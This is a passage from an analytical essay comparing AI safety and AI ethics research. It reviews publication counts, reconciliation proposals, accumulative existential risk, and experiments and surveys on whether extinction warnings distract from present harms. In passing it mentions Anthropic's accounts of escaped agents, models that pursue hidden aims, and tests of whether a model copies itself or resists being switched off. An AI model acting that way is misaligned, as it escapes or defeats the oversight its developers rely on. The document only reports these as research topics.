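In *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro made the other count and looked at what the papers were about. They analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to pick out likely safety and ethics papers from every title and abstract, and a second, more detailed reading confirmed 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics.

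Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The two fields mostly share conferences. Nearly all the safety papers and two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing.

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. The table lists the largest topics in the papers and some of the smallest.

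| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people struggle to check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of how idealised agents behave | 37 | 1.7% |
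| Scheming and deception | Look for models that pursue hidden aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure whether a model could help cause great harm | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Limit the damage from a model that may be working against its makers | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Study AI's part in biological threats | 1 | under 0.1% |

The last four topics account for 28 of the 2,182 papers. Adding scalable oversight and agent foundations, which also concern more capable future systems, raises the total to 178, or about 8%. Most of the other papers are about existing models. A researcher may study a chatbot's inner workings because they fear human extinction, but the chatbot's developers can still use the results now.

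There is more work on catastrophe than Silva and Oduro counted, because they left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They therefore did not count METR's reviews or Anthropic's accounts of its escaped agents, for example. Still, a safety paper picked at random from a leading conference is probably about a current model. The usual contrast, in which ethics deals with the present and safety with the future, poorly describes what safety researchers publish there.

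The two fields differ more in what they accept as evidence. About 38% of safety papers examine the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers. Ethics papers are about ten times as likely to study people, and 4.9% of them include audits, compared with 0.4% of safety papers.

Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. Their coding rule explains some of this difference, because it didn't count references to "harmful content" or to catastrophic risk alone. An abstract about preventing human extinction might therefore not have counted. The 11% does show that safety researchers seldom describe who in particular would be hurt.

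Silva and Oduro were mainly concerned with racial harm. Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because they classified most work on biased language models as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, regardless of field, and found that only 3 use the language of safety to describe racial harm.

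Several of the others are about programs that detect or remove toxic language. These programs are meant to make AI safer, but researchers found that they harmed speakers of African American English, and published the findings as ethics research. A developer who followed only the safety literature could easily install such a program and never learn about the harm.

### What each study calls safety

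Before scoring how far papers engage with the other field in their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to show in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that AI safety was broader than its reputation. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by a search in November 2023. The most common danger covered was noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", the category that includes hostile superintelligence.

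They think that presenting safety as the prevention of extinction does damage. Engineers who don't believe in the risk may feel that the field isn't for them, the public gets a false idea of what safety researchers do, and people who doubt the risk may resist safety measures in general. They don't want researchers to stop studying extinction.

However, their search made a broad result likely. Its terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so it was bound to find many papers about robustness. It also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk at length.

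| Study | What counts as safety | How this affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Making AI safe, robust or aligned, including programs that cope with messy data | Safety looks like a branch of ordinary engineering |
| Roytburg and Miller | Alignment and control, but also robustness, verification and explainability | Many "safety" authors may have no interest in AGI |
| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Safety starts very small in 2020 and then grows fast |

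Silva and Oduro classified papers very differently from Roytburg and Miller, mainly on safety. They matched 4,317 papers that both teams had classified, and agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their 1,882 safety labels. They put most of the other papers labeled safety under the reliability of ordinary systems or general machine learning.

So some of the separation that Roytburg and Miller measured may have nothing to do with disagreement about AGI. An engineer who teaches a camera to recognise road signs in fog has little reason to write papers with someone who studies biased policing, whatever either of them thinks about superintelligence. Likewise, the growth in Silva and Oduro's count owes a lot to the arrival of chatbots. Red-teaming and alignment training grew along with those models, and there were few such models to study in 2020. If safety were defined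 to include older work on reliability, the count would probably start higher and rise more slowly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defined safety research very broadly and Silva and Oduro defined it narrowly, yet both found that published work mostly deals with current systems. That shared finding is therefore more reliable than any of the individual percentages. It also means the two communities wouldn't need to agree on when AGI will arrive in order to reconcile, because they already study the same chatbots.

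### A new line, or more attention to the links

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to replace the dispute between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Someone who fears racist sentencing software and someone who fears superintelligence would then be allies against computer scientists who don't consider the social effects their responsibility.

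To illustrate the change, Baum rewrote a passage from a 2016 newspaper article in which Kate Crawford called the worry about superintelligence a distraction. In Baum's version, the celebration of AI as a scientific triumph distracts from problems that include both discrimination and the threat to humanity.

The new allies would encourage other AI researchers to care about social effects, do technical research that helps with both present and future systems, and bring people who understand AI into government. Baum advised them to talk mostly about near-term harms, which interest more people. Good habits formed now would remain when today's long-term AI became near-term, and some recruits might come to care about future generations.

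Under this plan, people need to accept only that AI should benefit society, which almost everybody already accepts. OpenAI says it is building AGI for the benefit of humanity, so it would qualify as societalist, although many ethics researchers think companies like it are the problem. Some ethics researchers might also dislike being counted as future converts to longtermism.

Baum mainly looked for projects that required no sacrifice from either side. But agreeing that society matters doesn't decide which side gets a grant when both apply for it. Baum also described the underlying conflict. People oppose racial bias because they believe in equality. But someone who values all lives equally may include the enormous number of people not yet born, and then racial bias in today's courts looks minor beside a threat to everyone's future.

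In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the split into two camps a mistake and thought the connections between the two perspectives deserved more attention, according to a summary by CSER, the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk.

Researchers can accept that near-term and long-term AI problems are connected without changing sides, but they may still find the connection unimportant. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe how a longtermist might reason that present problems won't have lasting effects, or that much larger changes will outweigh them. They reply that present problems could leave society more vulnerable to advanced AI later. That is plausible for mass surveillance, which might keep a government in power for decades. It is much less obvious for an unfair loan decision, though the decision may still be a serious wrong to the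 person who was turned down.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

Stix and Maas propose an incompletely theorised agreement, an idea from constitutional law in which people settle on what to do and leave aside their reasons for doing it. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters could agree to oppose torture without first deciding whether rights come from God, reason or custom. They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the dispute behind it won't end soon.

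They suggest several subjects on which the two communities could work together, including military AI, disinformation, surveillance and norms for publishing research that others might misuse. Someone concerned with the present might support limits on surveillance to protect privacy, and a longtermist could support the same limits for fear that one generation will use the technology to impose its values on all later ones.

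Stix and Maas base their case for unity partly on history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a common set of policy goals and built contacts in both Washington and Moscow, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, argued in public in the early 2000s about how far their field could go, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to influence policy. These cases show that experts with different backgrounds can hold to a common policy for years. They can't prove that united experts get their way, because they are few and hand-picked, and the treaty also suited both governments.

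Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time. Stix and Maas acknowledge that people who agree without discussing their reasons don't know when their agreement will end. Such people may also settle too soon, when further argument would have led them to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst result would be a vague statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which leaves the disagreement in place and changes nothing.

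Even when the two communities support the same testing law, their reasons for staying apart can quickly return. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher may both want developers to test their models before release but disagree about which tests to require. One wants error rates for different racial groups, and the other wants to know whether the model can copy itself to another computer. A government with enough money can require both, but the EU's Code of Practice makes tests for loss of control compulsory, and its drafters moved discrimination to the optional risks.

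A statement published on 18 November 2026 is a recent example of people agreeing for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety, which organised both this statement and the one-sentence extinction warning of 2023, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

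The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long argued that fears of an AI takeover are misguided. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark saying in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He and Pinker very likely signed for different reasons.

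They could sign the same text because its complaint is that Anthropic isn't acting on its own warnings, and people can object to that without believing the warnings. A safety researcher who thinks Anthropic is taking a terrible risk could agree with the complaint, and so could an accelerationist who thinks the company is exploiting an imaginary risk.

But they share only a judgement about one company. If someone proposed a ban on self-improving AI, many of the safety researchers would presumably support it and the accelerationists would not. Stix and Maas wanted agreements on specific policies, and these signatories would probably disagree once a specific policy was proposed. Their joint signature is also no evidence that safety and ethics researchers can work together, because safety researchers and accelerationists are divided over a different question, whether AI should slow down.

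### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review of 383 papers, tried to give the two communities a common theory. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms build up, as greenhouse gases do, and gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

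Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, constant surveillance has frightened people out of speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then hackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust their governments or the news, nobody can organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

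The basic idea fits in one line:

*risk = chance of a severe shock × chance that society never recovers from it*

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a blackout this century. If a healthy society would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of never recovering, the risk of permanent collapse is 1 in 100,000. If propaganda, surveillance and unemployment raise the chance of never recovering to 1 in 100, the risk becomes 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how ordinary social harms could multiply an existential risk by a hundred without any AI trying to seize power.

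Fighting disinformation would then also reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh therefore wants two kinds of oversight. Many bodies would watch particular sectors and share what they learn, as financial regulators do, and a central authority would oversee the most advanced AI.

The step from collapse to permanent collapse is doubtful. Civilisations have fallen before and humanity has survived, as Kasirzadeh recognises. The reply is that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 showed. But connections also helped the world recover from the pandemic, as scientists in many countries shared data and companies produced vaccines within a year. Nobody knows whether connections would spread more help or more harm after a worldwide blackout.

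Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie and proposes computer simulations to study them. Until somebody finds one, people can claim that almost any harm brings society closer to collapse, and it is very difficult to prove them wrong. AlgorithmWatch's argument that rights violations could eventually lead to an existential disaster has the same weakness.

The theory also leaves out some of what each community cares about. As Kasirzadeh says, not every social harm has existential implications. A medical program that fails a small minority might never threaten civilisation, but its victims still deserve protection. Someone who expects a superintelligence to out-plan all of humanity may doubt that reducing misinformation and unemployment would stop it. People in both groups could therefore accept Kasirzadeh's account of accumulation without changing what they work on.

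### Testing the same system together

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) concentrate on how people behave towards one another. They want governments to put different teams in charge of different risks, and researchers to settle factual disputes with experiments. They also want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly when the other side is right. For example, an ethics researcher might admit that some recent progress in AI is more than hype, or a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss concerns about discrimination.

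Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject any attempt to bring the two communities together, and believe they are a minority, but give no figures. Some ethics researchers would cooperate if safety researchers first admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could admit this without giving up any belief about AI, though it would be awkward for those who work at such companies. Feelings were strong enough that Bristow and colleagues did not name the people they thanked for commenting on their drafts.

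Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions and shared benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. A shared benchmark might require a model to resist attempts to make it misbehave and to treat different groups fairly. The filters that harmed speakers of African American English would suit such a test well. Safety researchers could measure how much abuse a filter catches, and ethics researchers could measure how often it wrongly blocks harmless messages in different dialects.

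Suppose filter A catches 95% of abusive messages and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English but 12% in African American English. Filter B catches 92% and wrongly blocks 3% in both. A would score higher on a test that counts only abuse caught, but the joint test would also show that A wrongly blocks harmless messages in African American English four times as often as B. The results wouldn't settle whether the extra abuse A catches is worth that unfairness, but researchers could debate it using the same numbers.

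The two groups could do this without agreeing about AGI or the value of future generations. They would only need a system that both have a reason to test, such as a chatbot. A joint test would add little on some safety questions, though. Whether a model resists being switched off, for instance, has no obvious counterpart in fairness research.

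## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Safety and ethics researchers will find it hard to work together if one group thinks the other is taking its audience. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made that complaint in a November 2026 interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). Mollick agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but said a thousand other worrying things were already going to happen. His main example was jobs. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and fears that nobody will discuss such policies while everyone is discussing whether AI will kill us.

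This form of the distraction hypothesis is reasonable because it assumes only that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislator has a limited number of hours in a week. The hypothesis could be true even if the danger is real and the people warning of it are honest. Richards and colleagues made the same argument in 2023 and added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that is already prominent tends to become more prominent.

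Finite attention doesn't settle what gets pushed out, though. A story about extinction might replace one about biased software, but it might also replace one about a new phone. The total can grow too:

*stories on present harms = all AI stories × share that are about present harms*

To tell whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, we need to know how much coverage those harms would have received without it. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 AI stories a month, 40 of them about present harms. After an extinction scare, it publishes 200 a month, 60 of them about present harms. A critic can accurately say that the share fell from 40% to 30%, and a defender that the number rose. But if the paper would have published 80 such stories without the scare, then the scare reduced coverage of present harms by 20 stories a month, even though the number rose.

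People who argue about distraction also mean different things by attention. Some mean what individuals worry about, others what newspapers and governments discuss, and others who gets funding. These can differ. For example, voters might worry about losing their jobs to AI while their parliament debates only superintelligence.

### The headline experiments

The best evidence concerns individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and 4,800 Americans in June.

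Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep tone and political slant the same across the groups.

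All participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each one. They came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. But participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

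| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would the impact be? | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
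| How great would the impact be? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually consider a value below 0.05 notable. Hoes and Gilardi had to adjust it because they were testing 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four *P* values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

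Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts decreases. Only one of the seven, an increase, has an adjusted p-value below 0.05. Reading about extinction may make people more worried about AI in general.

The awkward result comes from Study 2, where ratings of how much present harms would matter if they happened fell by 0.42 after people read about extinction. A critic would expect this, because a biased loan program looks minor next to the end of the world. The adjusted *P* value missed the usual threshold by 0.001. When the question was repeated in Study 3 with more people, the ratings rose slightly.

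Study 3's unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. That interval is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but is consistent with a fall of 0.1. So the article's title, which states that these narratives "do not distract", is a little too strong. The wording in the article's text, that there is no consistent evidence that they do, is better.

Oddly, participants also rated the impact of an AI catastrophe about the same as the impact of present harms. If they had been picturing everyone dead, one would expect a much higher rating. Perhaps the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference, or perhaps people who tick a box about catastrophe in an online survey don't imagine it very vividly. If the second explanation is right, the headlines may have had little power to distract them.

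The same experiments could also test whether headlines about bias and job losses make people less worried about extinction, because one group read only such headlines. Unfortunately, the article's main text gives no estimate of this effect, which matters because people who worry about extinction could lose public attention too.

### What five headlines can't show

Participants in these experiments read for a minute or two and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas people who follow the news see such headlines for months. The effect might build up over that time, or it might wear off as people get used to the headlines, and we can't tell which from a single exposure.

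A more serious limit is that the experiment added extinction headlines without taking anything away. It therefore tested whether fear of catastrophe reduces a person's fear of present harms. Mollick worries that the article about jobs never gets written. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of losing such an article, because the control group read nothing about jobs or bias either.

Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose which to address. Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies did ask people to rank the risks, and the first also invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers come closer to a choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

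Surveys of the public fit the experiments fairly well. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64%, followed by becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56%. More than two years of prominent extinction warnings had evidently not stopped people from worrying about work.

People also don't seem to separate near-term fears from long-term ones the way researchers do. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described an increasingly apprehensive American public that feared both that AI would wear away basic human abilities and that nobody could control it. The first fear is near-term and the second sounds long-term. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, similarly found hope and alarm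 in the same person. These users had chosen the product, so they may be more hopeful than most.

The evidence on individuals weighs against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but it can't show how such talk affects news coverage, laws or funding. The surveys and experiments all took place before the September 2026 alarm that Mollick was complaining about.

### Newspapers and legislators

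One way to check whether extinction dominates the news is to count the AI harms that articles report. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used a language model to identify 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The table gives the five largest categories for the United States. The shares total more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

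| Category | What it includes | Share of US articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Inequality, economic damage, harm to the environment | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, targeted manipulation | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, misrepresentation, abusive content | 20.2% |
| System safety and failures | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, loss of control | 20.0% |
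| Misinformation | False answers and false content | 19.5% |

The system safety category covers extinction but also problems such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so stories about extinction must make up less than a fifth of the total, perhaps much less. Extinction did not dominate the coverage in that period, at least among the articles that Allaham and colleagues could download. They got only 17.5% of those they looked for, mostly because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

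Within the system safety category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that don't work properly. But right-leaning outlets also gave a larger share of their articles to discrimination than any other group did, 36.1%. Some of those articles were complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. So a count of stories about "discrimination" includes many that most AI ethics researchers would not consider part of their subject.

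These shares are averages over almost three years, so they can't show whether stories about bias became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines. There doesn't seem to be a similar count for 2026.

An analysis from late 2023 tried to track attention over time, while almost everyone else on both sides simply asserted an answer. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before them. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of those warnings, gained Twitter followers faster at around the same time.

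Those are before-and-after comparisons, and ChatGPT had just increased general interest in AI. The analysis therefore used a simple causal model, which assumed that general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and present harms. It estimated the effect of interest in extinction on interest in present harms with general interest held constant. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

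The model works only if nothing else makes these searches move together, and many things could. Suppose a famous novelist sues an AI company in a week with little news about extinction. Searches about copyright would jump, searches about extinction wouldn't, and the model's results would suggest that interest in extinction had been suppressing interest in copyright. The author admitted that the evidence was weak for reasons like this.

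The critics' gains are also ambiguous. In the spring of 2023, journalists wanted someone to disagree with the open letters, and Bender and Whittaker did so very well. People who followed them then may have come for the argument about extinction rather than for anything about biased software. If so, the warnings brought the critics an audience but also determined what they had to talk about.

### Four links in the argument

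Most critics of extinction talk have something more elaborate in mind than search traffic. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper and blog articles. On their reading, talk of extinction is supposed to

- increase hype and investment in AI
- let technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves
- help companies steer public discussion towards the future
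- lead politicians to write laws about future AI.

Each of these is then supposed to draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each one is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did happen.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the anxiety at the same time. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic risks from the largest models. The legislature had passed SB 1047, so lawmakers were worried about those risks, but this did not stop them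 from dealing with deepfakes in the same session.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so a critic might want an independent assessment. Some of their evidence is also thin. To show that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, they point out that Google's chief executive called some biased pictures from Gemini "unacceptable". But a company can be expected to apologise when its product embarrasses it, so his comment is little evidence of what its lobbyists talk about.

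Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT is stronger, but it also weakens their case. If ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, interest in present harms should have risen a lot. If it only held steady or rose a little, talk of extinction may have drawn away some of the increase. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing racist text from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a developer who cared only about preventing one would not bother.

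Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have distracted policymakers from present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as less familiar dangers. In the months after the extinction statement, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe. The organisers chose this focus because governments can deal with other harms at home, just as they can deal with litter without a climate summit.

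Some later decisions fit the hypothesis better. In 2025 the British institute and the EU's code both kept loss of control as a concern but dropped or demoted discrimination. The American government, however, dropped fairness and "AI safety" together, so fear of extinction can't explain every such decision. To find out whether it explains the British and European decisions, someone would have to interview the people who made them or read their drafts.

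### Whose money is it?

In 2018, Krakovna divided the question into competition for media attention, funding and talent. She argued that near-term and long-term work hardly compete for funding, because they have different donors and draw on two growing pools of money with little overlap. Someone who gives money to prevent a takeover by superintelligence, for example, would be unlikely to spend it on data privacy instead.

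Work on existential risk certainly receives more money than work on present harms. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League look tiny by comparison, but they did grow, as did its grants to DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded.

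| Recipient of Ford Foundation grant | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in August 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $0.11 million | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.44 million |
| DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $0.33 million | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.55 million |

That November, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. This is good evidence that the warnings of spring 2023 did not drive donors away from this work, though foundations often take months to decide on a grant and may have begun planning some of this funding before the warnings. It doesn't show what happened in later years, and there seems to be no comparable tally of both kinds of funding for 2024 to 2026.

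Krakovna's argument also applies only to donors who have made up their minds. A government department, a university or a company's safety team has to divide one budget among several things. If a company's managers move two engineers from testing for bias to testing whether models help people make bioweapons, the bias team loses two engineers. If talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms, I would expect to see it in these organisations, but hardly any of them publish what they spend on each risk.

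Shifts in talent are easier to see. Krakovna thought the "brain drain" into advanced AI safety was negligible, partly because the field was so small. The field is no longer small, but by Silva and Oduro's count, ethics papers kept roughly the same share of the main conferences while safety papers multiplied. The newcomers to safety apparently came from elsewhere in machine learning, though some might otherwise have gone into ethics.

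Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh raise a different concern, that the attention given to existential risk has "perhaps overshadowed" decades of engineering work on making AI robust and reliable. They offer this as a possibility and don't try to measure it. Neither side of the argument often mentions this kind of work, such as keeping a camera working in fog.

### Who gets a hearing

Krakovna saw a conflict over only one resource, media attention. Although she worried about advanced AI, she would have been "very happy" if the media had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered the ethics and safety of existing systems instead. Most articles about superintelligence were alarmist and came with pictures of the Terminator. AI researchers read them, found them silly and dismissed the risk without ever encountering the real arguments.

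Someone who fears extinction has to judge whether talking about it in public wins over more people than it puts off. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues chose to avoid the subject and wrote about a cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence that speaking plainly about the risk persuades people, at least those who come to listen. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about half an hour, and the audience asked questions. People answered the same survey before and after the event, which asked, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely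 unimpeded.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

61% of the audience didn't change their answer, and the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one.

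These numbers have several limitations. About 180 people attended, but only 89 could be matched across both surveys. Forty others filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. There was no control group. The speaker co-wrote the study, and people who have just spent an hour with a likeable guest may want to agree with him. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about human extinction. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although that survey didn't ask people to assume that companies would be unimpeded.

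Still, it makes sense that newcomers' views changed most, since they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The "experts" changed least, and the two who did change their minds became less worried, though two people are too few to support a conclusion. The survey had no questions about bias or jobs, so we don't know whether the newcomers came away caring less about them.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found a different reaction among people who work with AI, such as data scientists and managers, whom they interviewed in 2021 and again in 2023. One said of "catastrophic" and similarly big words, "I switch off completely." Others who discussed moral questions tended to talk about either the benefits of AI or its risks, seldom both.

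Anthis and colleagues also think that a warning can lose its call for regulation as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", and an investor who hears the short version decides to invest. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of stopping AI, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is a better argument for the link between warnings and investment than a general suspicion of marketing, because it explains how an honest warning could have the wrong effect. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

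People who talk about present harms also meet resistance. Several of the professionals told Anthis and colleagues that a computer is only as biased as the data people feed it, or that AI is a collection of methods with no moral component. Someone who believes that can hear about biased hiring software and still conclude that the technology is fine. The engineers who could fix the problem may be the most resistant to hearing about bias.

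Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms may depend largely on what the audience already expects of AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, a study carried out at Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the company's staff with the American public. They found that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and that the two groups largely agree on what AI can do today.

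When an Anthropic employee warns that AI might kill everyone within ten years, most listeners don't share the forecast that makes the warning sound urgent. Their own experience may not help, because it is hard to fear where AI is heading if you have seen only what it does day to day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the public say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the technology during the September alarm as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory.

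Jobs are easier for the two groups to discuss. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong. The groups disagree about how fast AI will improve but reason in much the same way about what would follow. This gives some support to Mollick's choice of subject, because people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect a slightly better chatbot can still usefully discuss unemployment insurance.

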